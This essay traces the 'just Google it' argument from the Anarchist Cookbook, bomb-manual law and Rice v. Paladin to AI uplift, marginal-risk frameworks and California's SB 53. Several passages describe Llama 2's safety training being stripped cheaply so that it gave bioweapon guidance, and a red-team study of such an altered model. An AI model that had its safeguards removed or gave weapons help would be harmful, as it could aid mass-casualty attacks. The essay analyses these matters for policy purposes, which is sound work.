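# The Anarchist Cookbook and "Just Google It": Public Information as the Baseline for Judging AI Misuse

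## The Anarchist Cookbook and the American fight over published instructions

*The Anarchist Cookbook* is a manual of explosives, weapons, drugs and sabotage. William Powell, an American, wrote it as a teenager during the Vietnam War, and Lyle Stuart published it in New York in 1971. Today, when someone warns that an AI model could help a person make a weapon, a common reply is that the Cookbook has been on sale for half a century and that the rest can be found on Google.

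The "just Google it" reply is a claim about uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than without it. Any estimate of uplift needs a baseline, an assumption about what the person has without the model, such as books, a search engine or perhaps an older model. Much of the dispute concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can then run or alter these models, and nobody can recall them, as Powell found with his book.

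### Powell's book and its namesakes

In a letter written some thirty years later, which Ken Shirriff printed in *Anarchist Cookbook FAQ*, Powell said he wrote the book in 1968 and 1969, when he was 19 and angry that the army might draft him for a war he did not believe in. He worked alone, mostly in the New York Public Library, and took most of the contents from military and Special Forces manuals. A former roommate, who also wrote to Shirriff, remembered that the idea began as recipes to paste up on walls around Manhattan, and that Powell "was never an Anarchist". The Cookbook was therefore a compilation of public material, and Oxford University Press' *The legacy of William Powell and The Anarchist Cookbook* states that nothing in it was new.

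About thirty publishers rejected the manuscript, according to *Four Decades Later, Anarchist Cookbook Still Haunts Author*, in which the comics free-speech group CBLDF summarizes a long Harper's article. Stuart, who had built a business on books other publishers refused, printed it unedited. The roommate thought Stuart also had a political motive. The FBI was pressing librarians for the names of people who borrowed subversive books, and readers who bought the recipes in a shop would not have to sign for them. Stuart and Powell presented the book at a press conference in February 1971, where a heckler set off a firecracker.

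Stuart's firm took out the copyright in its own name, contrary to custom, and Powell did not understand the consequences until he wanted the book withdrawn. He became a teacher and a father, and was confirmed as an Anglican in 1976. Soon afterwards he wrote to Stuart that he no longer agreed with the book's central idea, that violence is an acceptable way to bring about political change, and asked him to let it go out of print. Stuart replied that the decision belonged to the copyright holder. Powell later asked the next publisher too, without success. He received no royalties from that publisher and called the book "misguided and potentially dangerous".

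Powell's letter dates the sale of the rights to the early 1980s, which is probably too early. Amy Sohn, in *America's most controversial publisher*, dates the sale of Stuart's company to 1990, when he started a new one, Barricade Books. Barricade was selling the Cookbook when Shirriff last updated the FAQ in 2001, but it could not have held the rights before 1990. Powell was also writing from memory, and he put the book's publication in early 1970, a year before the press conference. The best estimate for the sale of the rights is therefore 1990 or soon after, which would mean that the second publisher Powell petitioned was Stuart again, at a new firm.

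The Cookbook's reputation for inaccuracy is partly deserved. Its best-known error is a recipe for a nonexistent drug made from banana peels, which an underground newspaper had mentioned as a joke in 1967. Shirriff found four clear mistakes in a single paragraph of the book's chemistry, including the wrong symbol for arsenic and the wrong formula for alcohol. Some readers believe that the CIA or the FBI planted the errors to hurt would-be bombers. Shirriff thinks incompetence is more likely, since a wrong chemical symbol wouldn't sabotage a recipe. Yet the CBLDF summary also mentions a later FBI review that judged the explosives section "accurate in most respects". Both judgments can be right because Powell used different sources. He took much of the drug material from the underground press and from experience, and the explosives material from specialist works, although Shirriff shows that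 he simplified those works and made some things up. The criticism that the book is full of errors is fair, but it applies least to the explosives chapters, which worry people most.

Most of the files that circulate online under the book's name are different texts. Shirriff searched at length and never found the original. One file shared only the title, and Shirriff guessed that its author was a high-school student inventing recipes from hearsay. Others mixed scraps of Powell with material from elsewhere. The Department of Justice (1997) was also loose with the title, writing of the "Anarchist's Cookbook" in one part of a report to Congress and quoting an online "Anarchy Cookbook" in another. "The Cookbook" has become a name for a genre. A person who offers it as the baseline for AI may mean Powell's book, one of the online files or the army manuals that Powell copied, and these would give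 a reader very different amounts of help.

### The hearing of May 1995

Lawyers call this kind of writing, which tells people how to commit a crime or make a weapon, instructional speech. It became a national issue after 19 April 1995, when a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. Within hours someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the Internet. On 11 May a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Mayhem Manuals and the Internet".

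One of the witnesses, Frank Tuerkheimer, taught law at the University of Wisconsin and, as a federal prosecutor, had worked on the government's failed attempt in 1979 to stop a magazine, the Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*, he displayed a Department of Agriculture manual on removing tree stumps with explosives and a long entry from the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He argued that banning Internet postings would be futile because a terrorist would avoid a network where the police might trace him and would go to a library instead.

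Eric Easton (1995), in *Closing the Barn Door after the Genie Is out of the Bag*, adds that Tuerkheimer submitted a list of similar books from his university's engineering and agriculture libraries, which he compiled in the one day between his invitation and his statement. The list is a crude measure of the baseline, showing what a law professor who already knew what to look for could find in a day at a good library. His forecast about terrorists held up less well, as within two years the Justice Department was reporting bombing cases in which suspects had taken their instructions from the Internet.

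Senator Dianne Feinstein of California disagreed. "There is a difference between free speech and teaching someone to kill," she told the hearing. She thought a handbook on the Internet was nothing like a remote book that some physics student might come across on a back shelf, because it went out to anybody who might want to use it. People who argue about AI and search engines still disagree over whether to consider what is publicly available, as Tuerkheimer did, or who would actually find it and how easily, as Feinstein did.

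Tuerkheimer objected to the injunction, a court order that stops publication in advance, but he left room for other legal measures. He suggested that Congress, if it wanted to act, could criminalize sending such information electronically while knowing that it would further certain crimes. Arresting the sender would work better than an injunction, since it would stop him from using any channel.

### Easton's futility principle

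Easton, who taught law at the University of Baltimore, proposed turning the "already public" argument into a formal rule of constitutional law. He observed that courts often mention that a text is available elsewhere when they strike down an attempt to suppress it, but that they had never made this a formal test. Under his futility principle, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech creates a presumption against suppressing speech when the same audience can get the same speech through another medium or in another place.

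Under Easton's rule, the government can rebut the presumption by showing that it has an important interest largely or wholly unrelated to the content of the speech, and that suppression directly advances that interest even though the speech is public. In one of his examples, the Supreme Court let regulators bar a North Carolina radio station from carrying lottery advertisements that its listeners could hear on Virginia stations. Easton could accept that result because the government's interest was in staying neutral between states with and without lotteries, and the availability of the advertisements did not affect that interest. In another example, the Court struck down a ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels. The ban was meant to stop brewers from competing on strength, but brewers in much of the country could advertise the same figure anyway.

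He allowed further exceptions. A court may still forbid the copying of a copyrighted text, even if many copies are already in circulation, because copyright is a property interest. Someone who repeats a libel can still be liable for it. The Supreme Court had also left open whether a newspaper could be punished for printing information it got unlawfully, even if others could lawfully print the same facts. The principle applies most strongly to injunctions and less strongly to commercial speech, which gets less protection to begin with.

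The principle looked strong when applied to bomb manuals. Congress's only stated interest was in keeping the information from terrorists. That was an interest in the content itself, and a ban would serve it badly while libraries and encyclopedias held the same material. Easton thought a court using the principle would either strike down the law Feinstein wanted or require proof of more than a guilty state of mind. He acknowledged that he wrote as an advocate and that the principle might not change the outcome of a given prosecution.

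Easton's argument depends heavily on the phrase "the same audience". He treats availability as a yes-or-no matter, because any library patron who does not announce that he is a terrorist can read what a ban would remove from the Internet. But if some would-be bombers would never go to the library, or would not understand what they found there, the library and the Internet do not reach the same audience in any sense that matters for safety. Easton grants for the sake of argument that slowing the spread of public information may have some value, but he does not estimate how much.

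### What the Justice Department told Congress

Feinstein offered her amendment in June 1995. An early draft would have covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that others were likely to use the information for a federal crime; the version the Senate passed covered only people who intended or knew of such use. A committee of both houses removed the provision from the final anti-terrorism act in April 1996 and ordered a study by the Attorney General instead. Senator Joseph Biden tried to restore the amendment and lost 51 to 48.

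The April 1997 report supported Tuerkheimer's factual claim that anyone who wanted instructions could easily get them. A cursory search of the Library of Congress turned up at least fifty publications devoted largely to the subject. The FBI's Explosives Unit had collected another 48 or so underground titles, all easy to buy, and a committee member found more than 110 titles on one website. Even Reader's Digest had described a murderer's bombs in enough detail for a man in Kansas to copy them. The committee also considered whether its own report would make matters worse by naming titles and quoting extracts. It concluded that the material was already so easy to get that the report would "create no additional risk". People now apply the same reasoning to AI models.

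The Department of Justice distinguished two legal uses of the "already public" argument. It accepted the argument as an objection to a general ban, because the Supreme Court had held that the government cannot ordinarily punish the publication of truthful information once it is in the public domain. A ban on the underground books would almost certainly fail in court. It would also leave the same information available in encyclopedias and explosives industry manuals, which Congress was never going to ban.

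The public availability of information is no defence for someone who deliberately helps a criminal, because it has no bearing on his intent. The report's example is a bank's blueprint. A professor of architecture may give it to students, but someone who gives it to robbers to help them is an accomplice if they carry out the robbery, even if he copied it from a textbook or got it from city hall.

The Department acknowledged a weakness in this reasoning. A manual that a publisher sells to help criminals is not necessarily more dangerous than the identical manual sold for innocent reasons. Because the rule determines a publisher's guilt by intent, it doesn't measure how much the manual helps its reader, so neither side in the AI debate can use it as evidence about uplift.

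### Rice v. Paladin

Meanwhile, the courts were dealing with a publisher whose intent was, at least formally, undisputed. On 3 March 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her quadriplegic eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired him to inherit about $2 million from the settlement for Trevor's injuries. A year earlier, Perry had ordered two books by post from Paladin Press. One was *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a 130-page guide to contract killing from 1983 that had sold about 13,000 copies. Its narrator claims to be a professional killer, but according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual*, some believe the author was a Florida woman who first wrote it as a crime novel.

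The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a quick ruling on free speech, the two sides agreed on a set of facts. Paladin conceded that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, that it intended and knew that criminals would use the book to plan and carry out murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The families conceded that Paladin also sold to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who merely fantasise about crime. Both sides agreed that Paladin knew nothing of Perry's plans.

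The trial court dismissed the suit under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person for advocating lawbreaking unless the speech is directed at inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The judge found that *Hit Man* only taught its readers and did not incite them to such action.

In November 1997 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*. Judge J. Michael Luttig wrote for a unanimous panel that *Brandenburg* protects the abstract teaching that violence is right or necessary, which is different from teaching people how to commit it. Courts had long convicted people who aided crimes with words alone, including speakers who taught audiences how to file false tax returns. Another appeals court had ruled in 1982 that the First Amendment gave no automatic defence to a man who sold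 drug-making instructions by post. Luttig allowed that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely foresees misuse, or even knows of it, but not one whose purpose is to assist crime.

Luttig emphasized that the manual is written in the second person and the imperative, "as if the instructor were literally present" at the planning, the killing and the cover-up. He showed how the author anticipates a beginner's misgivings, such as guilt, squeamishness or fear of arrest, and talks the reader out of each one, "like a parent to a child". Under Maryland law a person can abet a crime by encouraging it, and a jury could treat this coaxing both as encouragement and as evidence of Paladin's intent. Luttig printed long extracts but cut some of the details to reduce the danger to the public, although the book had been on sale for fourteen years. The Justice Department's committee had faced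 much the same choice that April and had seen no added risk.

Paladin's insurer settled before the case reached a jury, and Paladin agreed to stop selling the book, though used copies remained easy to find online.

How far the ruling reaches depends on how one interprets Paladin's concessions. Paladin made them only for that one motion and kept the right to contest everything at trial. It also argued that it had "intended" criminal use only in the sense of knowing that some buyers would be criminals, but Luttig refused to let it rewrite the agreement. He himself stressed the "astonishing stipulations", called the case "unique in the law", and wrote that the ruling posed little threat to news reports, films that inspire imitators, and manuals on lawful activities.

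Luttig also held that, even without the concessions, a jury could have inferred the same intent from the book's declared purpose, its promotion of murder, its marketing and its lack of any other real use. When the victims of an attempted contract murder sued Paladin in Oregon in 2001, the publisher made no such concessions. The court let the case go forward on the book's content and marketing, and that suit settled too. Two courts have said that such a publisher may have to face a jury, but no jury has decided the question. The publisher of the Cookbook would probably have been harder to hold liable than the publisher of *Hit Man*, because the Cookbook includes pages of sixties politics, although Luttig noted that political motives had not protected the tax protesters.

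### The law of 1999

Feinstein and Biden brought the amendment back in June 1997, redrafted along the lines the Justice Department had proposed. Both used the report's findings on availability in the debate, as the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) shows. Feinstein argued that the material was now very easy to get and that this was a reason to legislate. The Senate approved the amendment 94 to 0. Negotiators from the two houses removed it again, and it became law only in 1999, as section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes how the measure took three Congresses to pass, partly because of First Amendment doubts that the Justice Department's report helped to overcome.

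The statute creates two crimes, each punishable by up to twenty years in prison. Both cover teaching or demonstrating how to make or use bombs, other destructive devices, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and spreading instructions for doing so by any means.

| | Who receives the information | What the prosecutor must prove about the person who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| First crime | Anyone, including the public at large | Intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence |
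| Second crime | A particular person | Knowledge that this person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence |

The wording of the second crime fixes a flaw in Feinstein's original, which required the giver to know that someone would use the information for a crime. Courts read knowledge of a future event to mean practical certainty, which prosecutors can hardly ever prove. The new text instead requires knowledge of the recipient's present intention, and the Justice Department reads it to cover a giver who was aware of a high probability of that intention. A bookseller must refuse a customer who says he wants to blow up a building, but may keep selling the same book to everyone else. Congress also made the law narrower than the Senate's 1997 version, which had covered any federal crime and many state ones.

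Neither crime makes an exception for information that is already public, unlike some later AI laws. A person who reads bomb-making instructions from a library book to someone he knows is planning a bombing commits the second crime. Someone who posts the same instructions publicly commits neither unless he has a criminal purpose, which is hard to prove. Robert Litt of the Justice Department had told the 1995 hearing that most people who posted such instructions added that they were for information only. Luttig thought similar disclaimers on *Hit Man* were meant to entice buyers, but he could weigh them against the rest of the book and Paladin's concessions.

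In the 1997 debate, Senator Bennett of Utah asked whether the amendment would cover a group that had posted instructions for blowing up fur farms, with a warning to make sure no animal or person was inside. Feinstein said she believed it would, if the individual had known the use would be criminal.

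## The case for judging AI against public information

### An exchange at the Senate

On 13 September 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted more than twenty technology executives, civil rights leaders and consumer advocates at a closed forum on AI. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, said his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, an open-weight language model that Meta had released two months earlier. Harris said the altered model gave instructions for a biological weapon when prompted. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

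This version comes from a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald, which relied on two anonymous people familiar with the meeting. According to a later press account, based on one such person and two unnamed senators who were present, the weapon was anthrax and Zuckerberg pointed to YouTube. In that account, Harris answered that such guides do not come up on YouTube and would not match the model's detail and guidance if they did. The discussion then moved on, apparently without anyone asking whether the instructions would have worked.

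In his prepared remarks for the day, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) instead argued that American companies should set the world's standard for open models, that outside scrutiny makes open software safer, and that wide access spreads opportunity. He added that Meta would reconsider if AI systems came close to superintelligence. Others have since developed the idea behind his retort to Harris into a serious argument.

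### The argument and its premises

According to this argument, a model that repeats public instructions for making a weapon adds very little to the danger, because a determined person could easily find them anyway and the real obstacles are materials, equipment and skill, which a text does not supply.

This argument is harder to refute than it looks because it gives two separate reasons to worry less about AI misuse. Nobody needs a model to get instructions that are easy to find, and even a secret recipe would not help much if the laboratory work is the obstacle. If finding the information is a hundredth of the total work, a model that finds it instantly saves the attacker only that hundredth. For the same reason, governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons guard enriched uranium much more closely than physics textbooks.

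There is also good reason to doubt that Llama 2 revealed a secret in Harris's demonstration. The model learned mainly from public text, so if its anthrax instructions were accurate, they were probably already public. If they were not public, a model that weak had probably produced something that merely sounded right. This argument does not account for the work of collecting scattered facts and throwing out the wrong ones, which a model might do for its user even when every fact is public.

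The premise that the information takes little effort to find is the weakest of the three. It fits a determined person, but the people a model helps most may be those who would have given up after an evening of searching. Senator Feinstein made much the same point in 1995 about the book on the back shelf. The premise about skill is stronger, but it holds only if a model supplies no more than a manual does. A model that answers questions might also pass on some tacit knowledge, the skill people normally gain from practice or a teacher.

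### Marginal risk in six steps

The most careful statement of the position comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their 25 authors include employees of Meta and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as well as many academics. They proposed to judge open-weight models by marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk that exists anyway. As a formula:

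marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The second term is the baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues allowed more than one choice. An analyst can compare an open model with web search, or with a closed model that people can use only through its developer's servers.

Their framework, which they adapted from computer security, has six steps:

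1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone hacker and a government have different resources.
2. **Existing risk.** How much of this harm already occurs, or could occur, without open models?
3. **Existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst now looks for what the release adds. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that exists already. A fraudulent email written by a model adds little if the usual filters catch it.
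5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Defenders will adapt, sometimes by using open models themselves.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as a forecast of how capable models will become.

The framework does not always favor release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two misuses. They judged that automated searches for software flaws posed little marginal risk, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged that sexual images of real people made without consent posed considerable marginal risk, because open models could produce images of a chosen person, ran on ordinary devices, and had already caused documented harm.

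A finding of low marginal risk applies to particular models at a particular time, and the low estimate for software flaws soon went out of date. By February 2026, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an assessment by international experts, described AI systems that could find flaws for criminals to exploit. It also described an AI agent that had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition.

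### A study with the wrong control

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The study on biological weapons was *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023). Most of the team worked at MIT or SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.

The researchers recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to play a bioterrorist who is open about his intentions. The participants had one to three hours to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which was chosen partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it would probably not cause a pandemic today. Each participant questioned both the ordinary Llama 2 and a version altered to remove its safety training, and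 could search the web to follow up on the models' suggestions.

The ordinary model refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information a person would need. No participant obtained enough of it, though one came very close. The researchers themselves asked the altered model about what participants had missed, and reported that it could answer if asked correctly. They estimated that it could guide a user through the easiest route in half an hour, provided the user could recognize and ignore its mistakes, which would be hard for a beginner. The participants lost much time to references and facts that the models had made up.

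The study compared a model with safeguards to one without, which shows what safeguards accomplish. It cannot show uplift over public information because it had no control group with internet access but no AI model. The researchers had also compiled their checklist from public sources, which supports the first premise of the skeptics' argument.

Kapoor and colleagues gave the study full marks for identifying the threat and partial marks for existing defences, because it mentioned some obstacles but left out others, such as controls on buying materials. They gave it no marks for the other four steps. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but is insufficient by itself to show that open models increase risk. The same caution applies to people who cite the framework as evidence of safety, because a study that never compared a model with the internet is not evidence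 that the two are equal.

Critics on AI forums were harsher, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict open models must show both that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lack of this information is what holds attackers back. They thought the study showed neither. One critic imagined a world in which good search engines appeared only in 2020. Researchers there could run the same experiment, find that students with a search engine locate alarming facts, and recommend controls on search. The analogy is a reason not to restrict a tool merely because it helped, but it doesn't show that the tool gave no help. Search engines in the imagined world would provide uplift, and people would accept it because search is so useful.

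One of the study's authors conceded online that a search-engine group would have made it more rigorous, and said the team had discussed the idea but decided against it. The author also agreed that the results did not establish an increased risk from the open models of the day, and said the main concern was future ones. In the paper, Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold at which open release does more harm than good, but that future models would. The author then asked whether the skeptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on ordinary biological research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be the exception.

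The question is a good one, but a skeptic can reply that electric light and paper also help a weapons laboratory, and that a tool that speeds up all of biology speeds up vaccines too. The disagreement then shifts from whether models help to whether they help attackers more than defenders, and a hackathon with 17 participants provides no evidence on that.

### Attempts as well as chances

Gopal and colleagues also responded to the claim that the information was available elsewhere. They argued that people constantly ask language models for things they could have looked up, because asking is easier, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". Several participants had learned within hours that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. If such encouragement leads more people to try, marginal risk can rise even when the model barely improves anyone's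 chance of success.

Suppose ten people a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100 people. A developer then releases a model.

| | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| Release improves only the chances | 10 | 1.2% | 12 |
| Release increases only the attempts | 30 | 1% | 30 |
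| Release does both | 30 | 1.2% | 36 |

When the release does both, the marginal risk is 36 − 10 = 26 expected deaths a year. An experiment that gives people a task and measures how well they do it would detect the change from 1% to 1.2%, which alone would add only two deaths a year. It would miss the extra attempts, because the experimenters decide who takes part.

The example probably overstates the newcomers' chances, since people who try only because a chatbot made it look easy are likely to be less capable than those who would have tried anyway. If the 20 newcomers each had a 0.2% chance, expected deaths would be 16 and the marginal risk six, still three times the effect of better chances alone. The marginal risk could even be negative, because an overconfident model might draw someone into an elaborate project that fails and away from a simple attack that would have succeeded. Anyone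 who says that public information makes the marginal risk zero is therefore making a claim about people's motivation as well as about what information is available.

### Official assessments, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported to the president on open-weight models. *Public Safety*, the report's chapter on weapons and hacking, clearly supported the skeptics, saying that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons relative to open sources on the internet. The agency added that information might not be the highest barrier, because physically making the agent still takes expertise and equipment.

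The endorsement was firmer than the evidence. A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA had said it was "unclear" how the information from open models compared with what people could find through closed models and search engines. The footnote to its flat statement cites no supporting study and offers a possible counterexample, Google's protein-structure model AlphaFold. Two trials from early 2024, one by RAND and one by OpenAI, had found no significant advantage over using the internet alone, but this doesn't show that there was none.

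NTIA also named developments that could change its answer, including training on confidential or specially selected data and a large improvement in multi-step reasoning. That improvement came quickly, with OpenAI's September 2024 release of o1, its first model trained to work through long chains of reasoning.

Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* in December 2024. They concluded that the available studies did not point to an immediate risk from the models of the time, but that many of those studies were speculative or methodologically immature. Both this review and the NTIA report are now dated, because they assessed models that developers have since replaced several times.

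The international experts' assessment, published in February 2026, is less reassuring. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the experts found that AI systems can write laboratory instructions, help troubleshoot experiments and answer technical questions, but that it remains very uncertain how much this increases real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making a weapon. The premise about materials and skill therefore holds only in a weaker form, as a reason to be uncertain about the added risk.

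The companies' position had changed more. In 2025 several released new models with stronger safeguards because, as AAP reported, tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices, people with little or no training in the task. That result does not show that the models give such help, but it does shift the burden of proof. In 2023 and 2024 skeptics could ask those who were worried for evidence, and by 2025 developers were taking precautions without it. Developers of open-weight models have fewer precautions available because users can remove the safeguards. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that, according to the 2026 assessment, misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

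### The boiling frog

Public information in 1995 meant libraries, bookshops and a small Internet. Today it could include open-weight models that anyone can download. A developer who includes those models in the baseline can say that a new release adds only a little to what people already have, and another developer can then say the same about the next release.

Critics compare judging each new model against the one before to the fable of the frog that stays in the pot because the water heats slowly. Suppose each model increases risk by 10% over its predecessor, and everyone considers 10% acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), an increase of about 160% that nobody approved as a whole.

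The baseline can change quickly. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Even a plain web search may now involve AI, since search engines put AI-written answers above their results.

As defenders of marginal risk argue, comparing a model with its predecessor is the right way to estimate the effect of one release. If an equally capable open model is already in circulation, nobody can recall it, and withholding a second one prevents little harm. But this comparison is the wrong basis for a policy on all releases, because releasing the predecessor was itself a choice. A regulator could instead fix the baseline at a date, such as the internet before capable chatbots, or limit the total risk as well as each increase.

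### The baseline in California law

California wrote a baseline into law with SB 53, in force since January 2026. The act requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One listed route is expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

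SB 53's definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a large general-purpose AI model. A 2026 Louisiana bill copied the clause. The availability of the information matters more under SB 53 than under the 1999 statute on bomb-making instructions, because SB 53 concerns what a developer must plan for, while the 1999 statute depends on the state of mind of the person giving the instructions.

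The words "other than a foundation model" largely protect the clause from the boiling-frog objection, because a developer can't count a rival chatbot's answers as public information. The protection is incomplete because people post AI-written text on ordinary websites, and the clause leaves unclear whether the source of that text is the website or the model.

It is harder to say whether a tailored dialogue is "substantially similar" to scattered documents. A developer could go through a conversation sentence by sentence, find each fact in some paper or forum post, and conclude that the whole exchange falls under the exclusion. That reading would exempt most of what a model could tell a novice, since models learn largely from public text.

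The wording better supports a narrower reading. The legislature wrote "form", which would be an odd addition if it were enough for the underlying facts to be available. A reply that finds the error in one person's experiment, and explains it at that person's level, may have no public counterpart. The act also distinguishes "assistance", which it lists as a danger, from "information", which it excludes when public. A developer that counted only facts would ignore the expert help that the act requires it to consider. Easton's futility principle, with its test of "the same audience", did not resolve this difficulty either.

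### Accepting the risk

Some people who favor open release do not base their case on public information. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, expects open-weight models that can help amateurs make weapons to cause serious harm. He weighs that harm against the benefits of releasing such models openly. A trial that found large uplift would increase the harm he expects but would not by itself determine whether he favors release.

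Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and that it ignores dangers nobody has thought of yet. The benefits they listed include faster innovation and science, outside scrutiny of models, and less concentration of power in a few companies. Greenblatt's approach requires estimating how much those benefits are worth in the same terms as the expected deaths, but the estimate would be unnecessary if Zuckerberg's retort were true.

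## What attackers did with manuals, and why a tutor may differ

### Manuals in the police files

People who say that AI models can add little to public instructions can point to decades of criminals who used such instructions. The Department of Justice gathered cases for its 1997 report to Congress. Agents found a copy of the Cookbook in the Georgia home of Walter Leroy Moody, who had killed a federal judge and a lawyer with bombs. A man in Kansas copied Moody's bombs from Reader's Digest. A bomber in Indiana had consulted the Cookbook in a police academy library. In Oklahoma in 1995, Ray and Cecilia Lampley and a third man began making a bomb from another manual, intending to destroy the offices of a Jewish organization or a civil rights group. The FBI arrested them before they could attack and found the Cookbook in the Lampleys' home.

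The Lampleys followed their manual, and the man in Kansas admitted copying the magazine. In many other cases investigators knew only that a suspect owned a book, and the Department acknowledged that it was inferring use from possession. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms counted at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered literature that suspects had obtained from the Internet. Few people had Internet access for most of that period, so most of these cases probably came late in it. The Department did not give the total number of bombings for comparison.

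It did report that bombing incidents had increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, according to an FBI survey. But it had "no empirical data" on what share of the increase, "if any", came from the spread of instructions. The FBI and the Bureau still expected manuals to keep playing a significant role in attacks. That was a reasonable forecast about use, but it is weak evidence of how many attacks would have failed without the manuals.

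The Department's cases also suggest that attackers accomplished less with manuals when the weapon was harder to make. Readers of bomb manuals sometimes succeeded. Four members of a Minnesota tax protest group learned to make the poison ricin from a mail-order pamphlet, but the FBI arrested them while they were still choosing targets. Thomas Lavy tried to cross the Canadian border with enough ricin to kill more than 32,000 people if each were given a separate dose. The Department knew of about 117 nuclear threats since 1970, and roughly half included sketches or phrases from public sources, but nobody had built a working nuclear device from published instructions.

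### The Inspire article

In the summer of 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an English-language online magazine. Its first issue contained an article called "Make a Bomb in the Kitchen of Your Mom". J.M. Berger, who studies American jihadists, said in PBS's *The Magazine That Inspired the Boston Bombers* that *Inspire*'s most meaningful innovation was combining incitement with instruction.

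The deadliest attack linked to the article is the bombing of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 260. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Dzhokhar A. Tsarnaev* (2013), alleges that Dzhokhar Tsarnaev had downloaded the issue and that he and his brother Tamerlan used pressure-cooker bombs, a type the issue explained. According to the Press Herald, an FBI agent testified at the trial that the article was on Dzhokhar's computer. PBS wrote that Dzhokhar reportedly told investigators the brothers had learned to make the bombs from *Inspire*.

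Prosecutors doubted that the article was enough. In a 2014 court filing, they argued that the bombs were relatively sophisticated and that the brothers would have had difficulty making them without training or help from others. No one was charged with giving that help, so either the brothers worked out the rest alone or investigators never found the person who taught them.

Other people who had the article were less successful. Police in Texas arrested Naser Jason Abdo, a soldier absent without leave, in July 2011 after a gun shop employee reported him. He had the article and bomb components but had not finished a bomb. In November 2011, New York police arrested Jose Pimentel, who was following the same article in a police informant's apartment. Ahmad Khan Rahimi, who also had copies of *Inspire*, injured about thirty people with a bomb in Manhattan in September 2016, but a second bomb he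 left a few blocks away did not explode.

Noelle Velentzas and Asia Siddiqui of New York had more help than any of these men. The Intercept (2015) reports that an undercover informant met with the two women for months. The informant found Velentzas reading a college chemistry textbook, recommended the Cookbook as more useful, and later brought her a printed copy with the relevant page bookmarked. The informant also supplied passages from *Inspire*, advised her on testing explosives discreetly, and went with both women to look at materials in shops. The Intercept argues that their amateurish efforts made progress only after this help. Prosecutors never alleged that they had completed a bomb. In 2019 both pleaded guilty under section 842(p), the statute Feinstein and Biden had worked for, to teaching and distributing bomb-making information.

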